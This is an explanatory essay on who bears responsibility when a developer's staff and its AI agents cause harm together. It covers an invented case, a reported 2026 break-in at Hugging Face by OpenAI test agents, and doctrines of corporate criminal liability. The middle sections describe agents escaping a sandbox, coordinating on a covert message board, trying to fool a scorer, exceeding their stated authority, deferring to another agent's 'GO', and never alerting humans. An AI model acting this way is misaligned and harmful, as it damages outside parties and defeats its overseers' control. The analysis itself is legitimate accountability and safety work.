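# Who is responsible when an AI developer's staff and its AI systems cause harm together

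## What does it mean for staff and AI systems to cause harm together?

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models. Its staff, the people it employs or contracts, increasingly work through AI agents, which are models that use software tools to take actions over many steps rather than only answer questions. Harm to an outsider can result from one employee's bad decision, but it can also result from the combination of several employees' small, defensible decisions and an agent's action that none of them asked for. Criminal law, civil liability, regulation and companies' own practices can all assign responsibility for such combined harm, but not always to the same party.

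### An invented case

Suppose an AI developer is testing a new model on programming tasks. On Monday a platform engineer gives forty agents the password to one account, because separate accounts would take a day to set up. That account also has administrator rights at a small data-hosting firm. The developer helped the firm move its databases two years ago, and nobody remembered to cancel the access.

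On Wednesday a test engineer removes a network filter that keeps the agents off the public internet, because it has been breaking one of the tests. The engineer plans to restore it when the test ends the following week. On Saturday night an alert about unusual traffic reaches the employee on call. Most such alerts are false alarms and the run looks healthy, so the employee lets it continue. At about three in the morning one agent runs short of storage space, finds the hosting firm's servers, logs in with the shared password and deletes a database to make room. The database held the orders of the hosting firm's customers.

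None of the decisions would have done damage without the others. With the filter in place, the password could not have reached the hosting firm, and without the password, the open network would have led only to a login page. "Responsible" has at least four meanings, and the answer to who is responsible in this case is different for each.

One is cause, and a common legal test for it is whether the harm would have occurred without the act in question. By that test, all three employees caused the deletion, as did the agent and whoever forgot to cancel the old administrator rights. Because a case like this has many causes, finding one does little to settle who is responsible.

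Culpability is narrower and means being at fault in a way that deserves blame, through intent, knowledge, recklessness (knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk) or carelessness. Nobody here intended the harm or knew it would happen. A strict manager might call sharing the password careless, but many competent engineers have shared one for a week without consequences. Someone can also be culpable when no harm results. An engineer at another company who removed the same filter for the same reason, and by luck caused no harm, was as careful or as careless as this one.

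Liability is a legal obligation to pay, be punished or obey an order. It often requires culpability, but not always. If the developer promised the hosting firm to cover any loss that came through the developer's access, the developer owes the money even if a judge finds all three employees blameless. The agent owes nothing, because it has no assets and no court can order it to pay.

Remedial duty is the duty to put things right by stopping a harm, repairing it, compensating for it or preventing its repetition. Sunday's on-call worker, who had no part in the harm, starts a shift at eight, finds the agent still logged in and has to cut it off. The test engineer has to restore the filter, whether or not they are to blame, and somebody has to call the hosting firm. These duties can fall on people who did nothing wrong, and they cannot be put off until everyone agrees who is to blame.

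Staff and an AI system can cause harm together without sharing a plan, as the three employees and the agent did. The case is simpler when an employee orders an agent to break into a competitor's network, because the agent is then the employee's tool. Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm required both the staff's decisions and the agent's action, and no single employee did anything that looks like a serious wrong.

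### How much of the work agents now do

The agent's part in the example is realistic. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks at these companies and in METR's own tests routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or seem to finish it. METR's definition of overreach includes getting around safeguards and using resources the agent was not meant to have. An agent that logs in to another firm's server to get disk space fits that definition well.

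METR also found that agents were doing significant engineering work inside the companies. When progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making a program run faster, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were noticeably weaker at tasks that called for strategic judgement.

Later figures come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic treats this as an overstatement of the real productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Google puts its own share at 75%, up from 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's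 *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, has the most recent numbers for research as distinct from code. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In May, the agents' total had still been below the humans'. The measure counts running time, not results, so it does not mean that agents did three quarters of the research. OpenAI also reported that more researchers were running four or more agents at once, including agents started by other agents.

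There is little public evidence of how much of this work humans review. Google says human developers review the code its models generate, which leaves open how closely they read it. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. It describes human review as a new bottleneck but gives no figure for the share of merged code that a person reads. OpenAI instead measured how often researchers intervened while an agent was working. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful attempts. In the rest, an agent did the equivalent of half a day's work or more without anyone redirecting it. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

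*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that use software teams, comparing those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later. People in these firms checked more after the firms adopted agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. But there was also more to check, and a backlog puts pressure on everyone involved to approve changes without enough scrutiny.

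Colleagues may also know less about each other's work when they turn to agents for help. At OpenAI, researchers now post less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because agents now do the troubleshooting. An employee quoted by Anthropic said the small favours colleagues used to do for each other created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". The engineers in the invented case lacked that awareness. If the test engineer had asked the platform engineer for help with the broken test, one of them might have noticed that forty agents with a powerful password were about to lose their filter. Another Anthropic employee described losing track even of their own work, writing "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore" about days when everything breaks.

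### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called part of this difficulty the problem of many hands, long before there were AI agents. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern government does, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extended the problem beyond government to complex organisations in general.

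Thompson rejected the two usual ways of assigning responsibility. The hierarchical one puts it on whoever is at the top. In the invented case, that might be a head of research who had never heard of the filter, and the hosting firm would learn nothing from that person's resignation about why its data vanished. The collective one puts responsibility on the whole group, including the colleague who was on holiday all week. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to bring the outcome about, and whether that person acted freely and with enough knowledge.

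Employees can answer each question with a different excuse. "My password did nothing until someone else opened the network" is a weak excuse about cause, because an act can be a cause without being the only cause. "I had no idea the account worked at another company" is an excuse about knowledge, and whether it succeeds depends a good deal on how the outcome is described. Nobody could have foreseen that an agent would delete a particular firm's order database at three on a Sunday morning, but all three employees might have foreseen that an agent with too much access and no filter would do something outside its task. The excuse has become harder to make since May 2026, when METR published evidence that agents routinely overreach.

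Investigators can ask what each person is responsible for and still not account for the whole harm. The platform engineer may answer for a badly chosen password, the test engineer for a missing filter and the on-call worker for a hasty look at an alert. These faults differ in kind and seriousness, and none of them is the destruction of another firm's records. Even together, they may not add up to that harm. Investigators who confuse this with a case in which no individual is responsible for anything will either let everyone off or blame the whole loss on whoever made the last mistake.

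Some philosophers think the second situation occurs. Philip Pettit described a "problem of no hands", in which a group agent (an organisation able to form aims and act on them in its own right) is responsible for an outcome although none of its members is. Others speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) replied to both Thompson and Pettit that theorists are too quick to declare that such shortfalls exist "in principle", and that the fault lies in their method of analysis. Their caution seems right for the invented case, at least as a starting point. The three employees are hard to judge mostly because of missing information that an investigator can find: who knew about the old administrator rights, what the alert displayed, and how often people had switched the filter off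 before.

Whether anyone finds out who is responsible depends on four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). The first was the problem of "many hands", since teams write software and combine it with other teams' software. The second was that if everyone regards bugs as inevitable, nobody answers for a particular error. The third was that people blamed the computer. The fourth was that software companies claimed full ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what they did.

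All four still apply to AI agents, but with some changes. The excuse that bugs are inevitable is somewhat weaker. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes to its code, and it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs could be avoided with today's tools, even if the reviewer did not exist when the engineers made the mistakes. The reviewer also missed other bugs, so installing one does not fully solve the problem.

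In 1996, blaming the computer was usually an evasion, because the program did what its programmers had written, including their mistakes. In the invented case, "the agent did it" is true, because no one told the agent to log in to the hosting firm or delete anything. But it is true only as a statement about cause. It does not establish whether the engineers were careless, who will pay for the lost orders, or who will take the password away from the other thirty-nine agents.

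### Incident regimes

Those last matters need an answer by Sunday lunchtime, long before anyone has worked out who is to blame. An incident regime is the set of rules and routines that decide who investigates a harm, who is told about it and who pays. Some of these come from public law, such as a statute that requires a company to notify an authority, and others come from contracts and insurance policies. The company sets the rest itself, including which employee takes charge in the middle of the night, how long it keeps its logs, and whether an engineer who admits to removing a filter can expect to be thanked or disciplined.

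The invented case would strain most such arrangements. To the hosting firm, the deletion looks like the work of an old business partner who logged in with a valid password. Only the developer's records show that an agent did it and why the agent was able to, so the hosting firm depends on the company that harmed it for the facts it would need to make a claim. The three employees at the developer who understand the failure best also have the most to lose by explaining it. A company lawyer may want to wait until the facts are clear before telling anyone, while the hosting firm wants to know at once so that it can start restoring a backup.

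Bringing in an outside investigator helps, but the investigator may depend on the developer for data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) investigated how roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI gave it. OpenAI provided a fuller set only in mid-August, after METR had noted that its data were incomplete. METR said the wider access greatly strengthened its report.

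## Who did what when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The intrusion happened during a test of how well AI models can hack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of text that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be and which safeguards it needs before release. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents working on these tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which was not one of their targets.

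Most of what the public knows comes from two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July, including what its staff did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives METR's findings on the agents, mostly for the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed that the investigators would not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents' actions, but relies almost entirely on OpenAI for information about what its staff did.

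### How staff set up the test

OpenAI's public products use classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Staff ran ExploitGym without them, because the test couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that come with OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, reports that in a later experiment, the product's instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

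With these safeguards off, safety depended on the sandbox, a computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so staff let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted internally. Many agents shared one credential for it. In May and June, agents used that credential to leave each other notes in the store, which required no hacking. On 26 June, they used the credential as a starting point for gaining administrator rights.

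The shared credential was probably not a direct cause of the attack on Hugging Face, because staff withdrew it from new work on 5 and 6 July. It contributed earlier, because the research model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when the notes and an unintended route to the internet were available. The model's agents looked for both again in July.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. The unsolved share is lower, at 22%, probably because an agent can sometimes get the right flag by another route. Hard tasks are normal in a test like this, and an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible.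 But staff gave some agents far more reasoning time than OpenAI's customers can get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

Training had also taught the model bad habits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Each such reward makes similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure had increased during the run. Staff had not set out to teach this; they wanted a persistent model that worked well with other agents, and the automated graders mostly checked whether a task had the right result.

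### The warnings before 7 July

The earliest known warning came months before the intrusion, when two employees told senior executives that they were worried about security in the testing of new models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees thought OpenAI was not monitoring the models properly during tests, and they said no extra security measures followed, according to the investigation's opening, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI replied that it takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026)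 in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

In May, the agents' own behaviour also showed signs. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way to the internet through the store. Other agents, in unrelated research, had used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this is connected to the July intrusion.

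Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this as something OpenAI "knew in late May". OpenAI has admitted only that one of its teams saw it. There is more than one legal answer to whether a company knows what one of its teams has seen.

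On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the store, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They worked out that agents were using the store as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic grew until the store crashed late on 4 July. Responders who investigated on 5 July found an administrator-level compromise. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they knew about and built a new copy, which erased the message board. On 6 July OpenAI told the store's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident were unaware of the message board and did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with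 each other. Yet responders had identified such a board on 27 June.

The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### What the agents did

The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet about three hours later. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help in the rebuilt store, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By the end of 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the others ran on the released GPT-5.6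 Sol.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also used accounts on other services, including a customer's application at the cloud company Modal.

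OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure, on 21 July, that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of finding the board. The agents worried that the scoring program might check how they had obtained a flag, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. The attack on Hugging Face therefore gained the agents nothing, since they could have handed in their flags on 9 July and received full marks.

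Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged the same limit but disregarded it, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, so they had not simply misunderstood what the testers wanted.

A few agents refused. One judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". But of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. OpenAI also describes an agent that stopped because it had no authority to harm an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and resumed. No one at OpenAI had authorised any of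 this. None of the agents in METR's records alerted a human.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face made its announcement. According to OpenAI's own timeline, they realised this four days after the announcement.

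Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to the package store. Within three hours, agents had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Staff began to stop the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies compared evidence and concluded they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

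The 21 July disclosure also states that OpenAI's security team found the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but that alert concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI. Hugging Face had dealt with their actions against it six days earlier.

### Is any one contribution blameworthy on its own?

The table sets out the main contributions in rough order of time. Its last column lists criticisms that someone could reasonably make, not findings.

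| Contributor | Act or omission | What they knew | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives who received the employees' emails, months before | Replied that tests had to go ahead quickly | Two employees thought the monitoring of tests was inadequate | Put the release date ahead of a warning |
| Staff who trained the research model, May and June | Let the grading reward agents that broke out of their exercises | Models often cheat for rewards, though perhaps not how far this one went | Checked too little how agents earned their rewards |
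| Staff who set up the tests | Turned filters off, gave agents a shared store and ran no monitor on their reasoning | The agents would try to hack, but the store's flaws were unknown | Relied too heavily on the sandbox |
| Internal team, late May | Saw the warning signs; its next step is unknown | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet | Failed to pass this on, if it did fail |
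| On-call staff, 27 June | Advised that the run need not stop | Agents were using the store as a board and as a route into the network | Underrated a serious sign |
| Leaders of the response, 5–6 July | Closed the known holes and rebuilt the store | Agents had gained administrator rights, but the leaders did not grasp the board's significance | Did not find out how the agents had got so far |
| Whoever approved the restart, 7 July | Let the tests resume | Unknown | Resumed before anyone had explained the agents' behaviour |
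| About 700 agents, 10–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Many noted that the attack was outside their task | None in law, since an agent is not a legal person |

People outside OpenAI also contributed to the break-in. JFrog's software and Hugging Face's own systems had undiscovered flaws, and Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public. Without these, the agents would have needed another way in. But this doesn't make the outsiders responsible in the sense that matters to Hugging Face's customers.

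Other recent incidents are easier to judge than OpenAI's, where staff had tried to keep the agents offline. Meta and Anthropic have both disclosed that models attacked real companies during testing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, both traced the problem to a contractor, Irregular, that had wrongly left the models connected to the internet. The models still carried out the attacks, but an investigator can identify one incorrect setting and ask who chose it.

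Turning the filters off is the easiest decision in the table to defend, because a developer that tests only a restrained model will underestimate what someone could do with an unrestrained one. The missing monitor is harder to defend. OpenAI already had programs that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of misconduct. These programs covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which staff had removed the other safeguards and asked the models to hack.

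There is a case for blaming the on-call staff of 27 June, who had the alert, understood what the agents were doing, and would have lost little by stopping the test. But network scanning is normal in a hacking test, and they may not have heard about the disallowed internet access in May. Stopping the run probably would not have prevented the intrusion either. On 5 July, staff took the more drastic step of taking the whole store offline, yet agents rebuilt the board within days of the restart and found a new route out. A stop on 27 June would have helped only if it had led someone to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating.

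The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, use a message board to move through the network and seize administrator rights. The response of 5 and 6 July fixed specific flaws in the store but did not address the agents' tendency to look for flaws whenever they got stuck, and the new tests contained the same 198 unsolved tasks. Approving the restart with all these facts would have been reckless, but there is no evidence that any one person had them all. Whoever approved it may have known only about the crash and the repairs.

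The executives could be in a worse position. If the emails described the risk clearly and the executives went ahead only to keep a release date, that comes close to recklessness. But general complaints about monitoring are common in fast-growing companies, and an executive can reject one in good faith. Much depends on how the emails were worded and whether they concerned hacking tests.

On the present evidence, several people may have been careless, but no single lapse matches the scale of the harm. OpenAI attributes the incident partly to its own procedures, citing "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". The three employees in the invented case could say that nothing like it had happened before, whereas OpenAI's staff had about six weeks of warning signs. Those signs were scattered among people who apparently did not put them together.

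### What OpenAI has left unexplained

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. By this it means evidence that highly capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. The term is a reasonable description of what the world learned in July, but it fits OpenAI less well because there had already been several warnings inside the company.

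In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of those earlier signs "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a claim about cause. In the post published the same day, it uses "should have" instead, which comes close to admitting fault.

Both documents also state that OpenAI's current monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but it is not a fair measure of what staff could have caught in July. OpenAI improved its methods for detecting these kinds of behaviour while investigating this same incident. A page also does not stop a run by itself. An alert reached responders on 27 June, and the run continued. OpenAI has since written stricter rules about what responders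 must do.

It is more useful to ask why OpenAI's existing monitors were not running on these tests. Someone may have decided against it to save money or time, which would be a choice that a named person has to justify. Or two teams may each have assumed the other was watching, which would be a gap in the organisation. OpenAI has not publicly established which it was.

Its account of the other human decisions also lacks detail. It does not identify the team that noticed the problem in late May or the people that team told. It also omits the reasons for the advice of 27 June, who approved the restart and what information they had. OpenAI could describe the roles of the staff involved, what they had been told and what the rules required of them without naming anyone. Naming junior staff in public would be unfair and might discourage others from reporting problems.

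At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, but do not know what it was or why it ran. It may have been routine maintenance, but if a person stopped the agents because something looked wrong, somebody at OpenAI had noticed trouble a week before the alert that OpenAI credits with the discovery.

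OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's summary shows that the instructions limited agents to the specified flaw. The full text would show whether they included anything about other companies' systems or about what to do when a task seemed impossible.

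The incident may also have been wider than OpenAI first disclosed. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, citing new evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with each other. He also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. METR's investigators, by contrast, praised OpenAI's staff for answering their questions, although the agreed scope of their investigation excluded the decisions in the upper rows of the table.

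Some answers may come from state officials or from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and The Next Web reports that 15 states have told it to preserve its documents.

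## Can a company be guilty when no employee is?

Most serious crimes combine a forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, so courts and legislatures have devised rules of attribution, under which an act or a state of mind counts as the company's. The oldest rules make a company guilty because one of its employees is. Newer rules combine what several employees know, base guilt on faults in how the company is run, or penalise it for lacking proper controls.

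A simplified version of the OpenAI incident shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an AI developer is testing how well its agents can hack. Its training team notices that agents have found a way onto the internet. Its testing team notices agents leaving each other messages when they should be working alone. Its infrastructure team finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and repairs the server. Each team files a report, but nobody compares the three. The head of research, who has heard only about the repair, approves more tests, and the agents break into another company's servers.

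Suppose also that everyone at the invented developer did what a competent colleague would have done with the same information, which may not be true of everyone at OpenAI. Any guilt then has to be the company's alone.

### Borrowing an employee's guilt

The oldest rule for holding a company guilty is respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), and US federal law has the broadest version of it. A company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court approved this rule in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. The railroad's managers had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers, which a federal statute prohibited. The Court reasoned that corporations by then did most of the country's business, and that the government could not control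 such abuses if corporations were immune from punishment.

A company can be convicted for the act of a junior employee, even one who was disobeying orders. In a 1972 case, a buyer at a Hilton hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop dealing with a supplier that would not pay into a fund for attracting conventions. The buyer's managers had forbidden this, and the buyer admitted to acting out of personal resentment. A federal appeals court still upheld the company's conviction.

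To convict a company, prosecutors do not have to convict an employee, and they do not always have to identify one. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen stood trial for obstructing justice in 2002, the judge told the jurors that they did not have to agree on which employee had acted corruptly, but they did have to believe that someone had. In the three-team case nobody committed a crime, so there is no individual's guilt to attribute to the developer.

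English law was much narrower. For most crimes that require a guilty mind, prosecutors had to show that the offender was the company's "directing mind and will", which in practice usually meant a board member. In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the shop's manager had not checked. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the offence was another person's fault. The House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior to count as Tesco itself, so the manager was "another person" and Tesco's defence succeeded.

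The rule's best-known failure came after the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open. The crew member who should have closed them was asleep, the officer who should have checked had left for the bridge, and the captain assumed the doors were shut because nobody had reported otherwise. Captains had earlier asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore had dismissed the request, one of them with a joke. A public inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" from the top of the company to the bottom.

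Prosecutors charged the operator and seven people with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but stopped the case against the operator and the most senior defendants because the evidence did not prove any one senior person guilty. English courts would not let prosecutors combine several people's lesser faults into one large enough for manslaughter. The rule therefore favoured big companies, where the people who make safety decisions are often far from the board.

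Parliament has since widened the rule twice. A 2023 statute made companies guilty of certain economic crimes committed by a senior manager, and section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended this to every UK offence. Section 250 came into force on 29 June 2026, twelve days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage it. The manager must have acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The rule also covers foreign companies, but if all the conduct took place abroad, they are guilty only if the offence would apply to a company acting there.

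In *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law firm Slaughter and May points out that the new rule has no defence for companies with good procedures, and that the crime need not be intended to benefit the company. A company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole the company's money. By May 2026, prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version, so nobody knows how courts will apply the definition of a senior manager.

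The head of research in the three-team case would probably fit that definition, but it would make no difference, because a senior manager still has to commit the offence. The reform solves the problem in *Tesco*, where the manager was too junior, but not the problem in the *Herald* case, where the fault was spread across several people. A company with terrible controls still cannot be convicted under it if all its senior managers are innocent, even though one dishonest senior manager is enough to convict a company with excellent controls.

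### Adding up what employees know

American courts have gone further by treating a company as knowing the sum of what its employees separately know, a doctrine called collective knowledge. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 decision by the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that from one branch by handing a single teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

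The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court replied that large companies divide both work and knowledge among their staff, and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had all the information.

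But the employees' combined knowledge was not enough for a conviction, because the crime also required the bank to have broken the law wilfully. Jurors had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference". They could judge indifference by how the bank had trained staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

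The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts and acquitted McDonough and both head tellers. The verdict does not show whether the jurors thought any employee was guilty. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew that the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The jurors may have believed this and based the bank's guilt on the head teller's, even though they acquitted the head teller of the separate charge of aiding the offence. Or they may have found the bank indifferent as an institution.

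Later courts have been reluctant, with good reason, to add up intent in the same way. Facts known to different employees can be combined because each remains true whoever knows it, but intent is a person's attitude towards an aim, and people who each lack a criminal aim do not create one by working together. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. made a similar objection in 2010, in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC. It would not let the government prove that a company knew its claims were false by combining pieces of information that different employees held innocently.

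In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026), a professor of corporate law, argues that some US courts already recognise "collective scienter", a guilty state of mind formed by combining those of several people. Petrin also argues that this approach suits harms by AI better than looking for one person at fault. However, the examples are civil cases, in which a company that loses pays money but is not convicted of a crime.

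A clearer criminal example is the case against Pacific Gas and Electric, whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. Prosecutors charged the company but no employees. The trial judge allowed them to rely on collective knowledge, reasoning that a company with a legal duty to prevent violations could wilfully disregard that duty if its employees' combined knowledge showed that it had failed to carry it out. In 2016 the jury convicted the company of five pipeline-safety crimes and one count of obstruction. The safety convictions rested on specific legal duties, such as keeping records and assessing risks to old pipes, and prosecutors did not have to prove that the company intended to cause an explosion.

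Under this doctrine, the three-team developer would know that its agents could reach the internet, cooperate and take over servers. That knowledge would matter if the law made it a crime to knowingly run such agents without safeguards, but it would not show that the company intended a break-in. The bank's employees knew parts of an existing rule, so combining their knowledge gave the whole rule. Here, though, the three teams knew facts from which an alert reader would have predicted a break-in, but nobody made that prediction, so combining what they knew would not supply it.

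### Fault in the organisation itself

After the *Herald* case and several other failed prosecutions, Britain tried to make it possible to convict a company over a death without finding a guilty individual. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the company's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. The way senior managers organised the work must be a substantial part of the breach, but none of them has to be guilty of a crime.

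Jurors may consider whether the company's attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices encouraged the failure. A jury in the *Herald* case could then have judged the missing warning light, the careless reporting and the managers' attitude together. Prosecutors have mostly used the Act against small companies, where the senior managers are close to the work and a jury can easily see what they did. Because of the requirement about senior management, large companies still have some of the advantage they had before the Act.

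The three-team developer could be guilty under the Act only if someone had died, however badly it was organised. If the agents had disabled a hospital's records and a patient had died after receiving the wrong drug, prosecutors could argue that letting three teams close related warnings separately was a gross failure of organisation. They would first have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, which its lawyers would dispute.

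Australia's federal Criminal Code is broader because it covers many kinds of federal offence. If a crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors must show that the company authorised or permitted it. They can do this by proving that a "corporate culture" directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the violation, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices across the company or in the part where the offence occurred. If the crime requires only negligence, a court may combine the conduct of any number of employees and judge the company as a whole.

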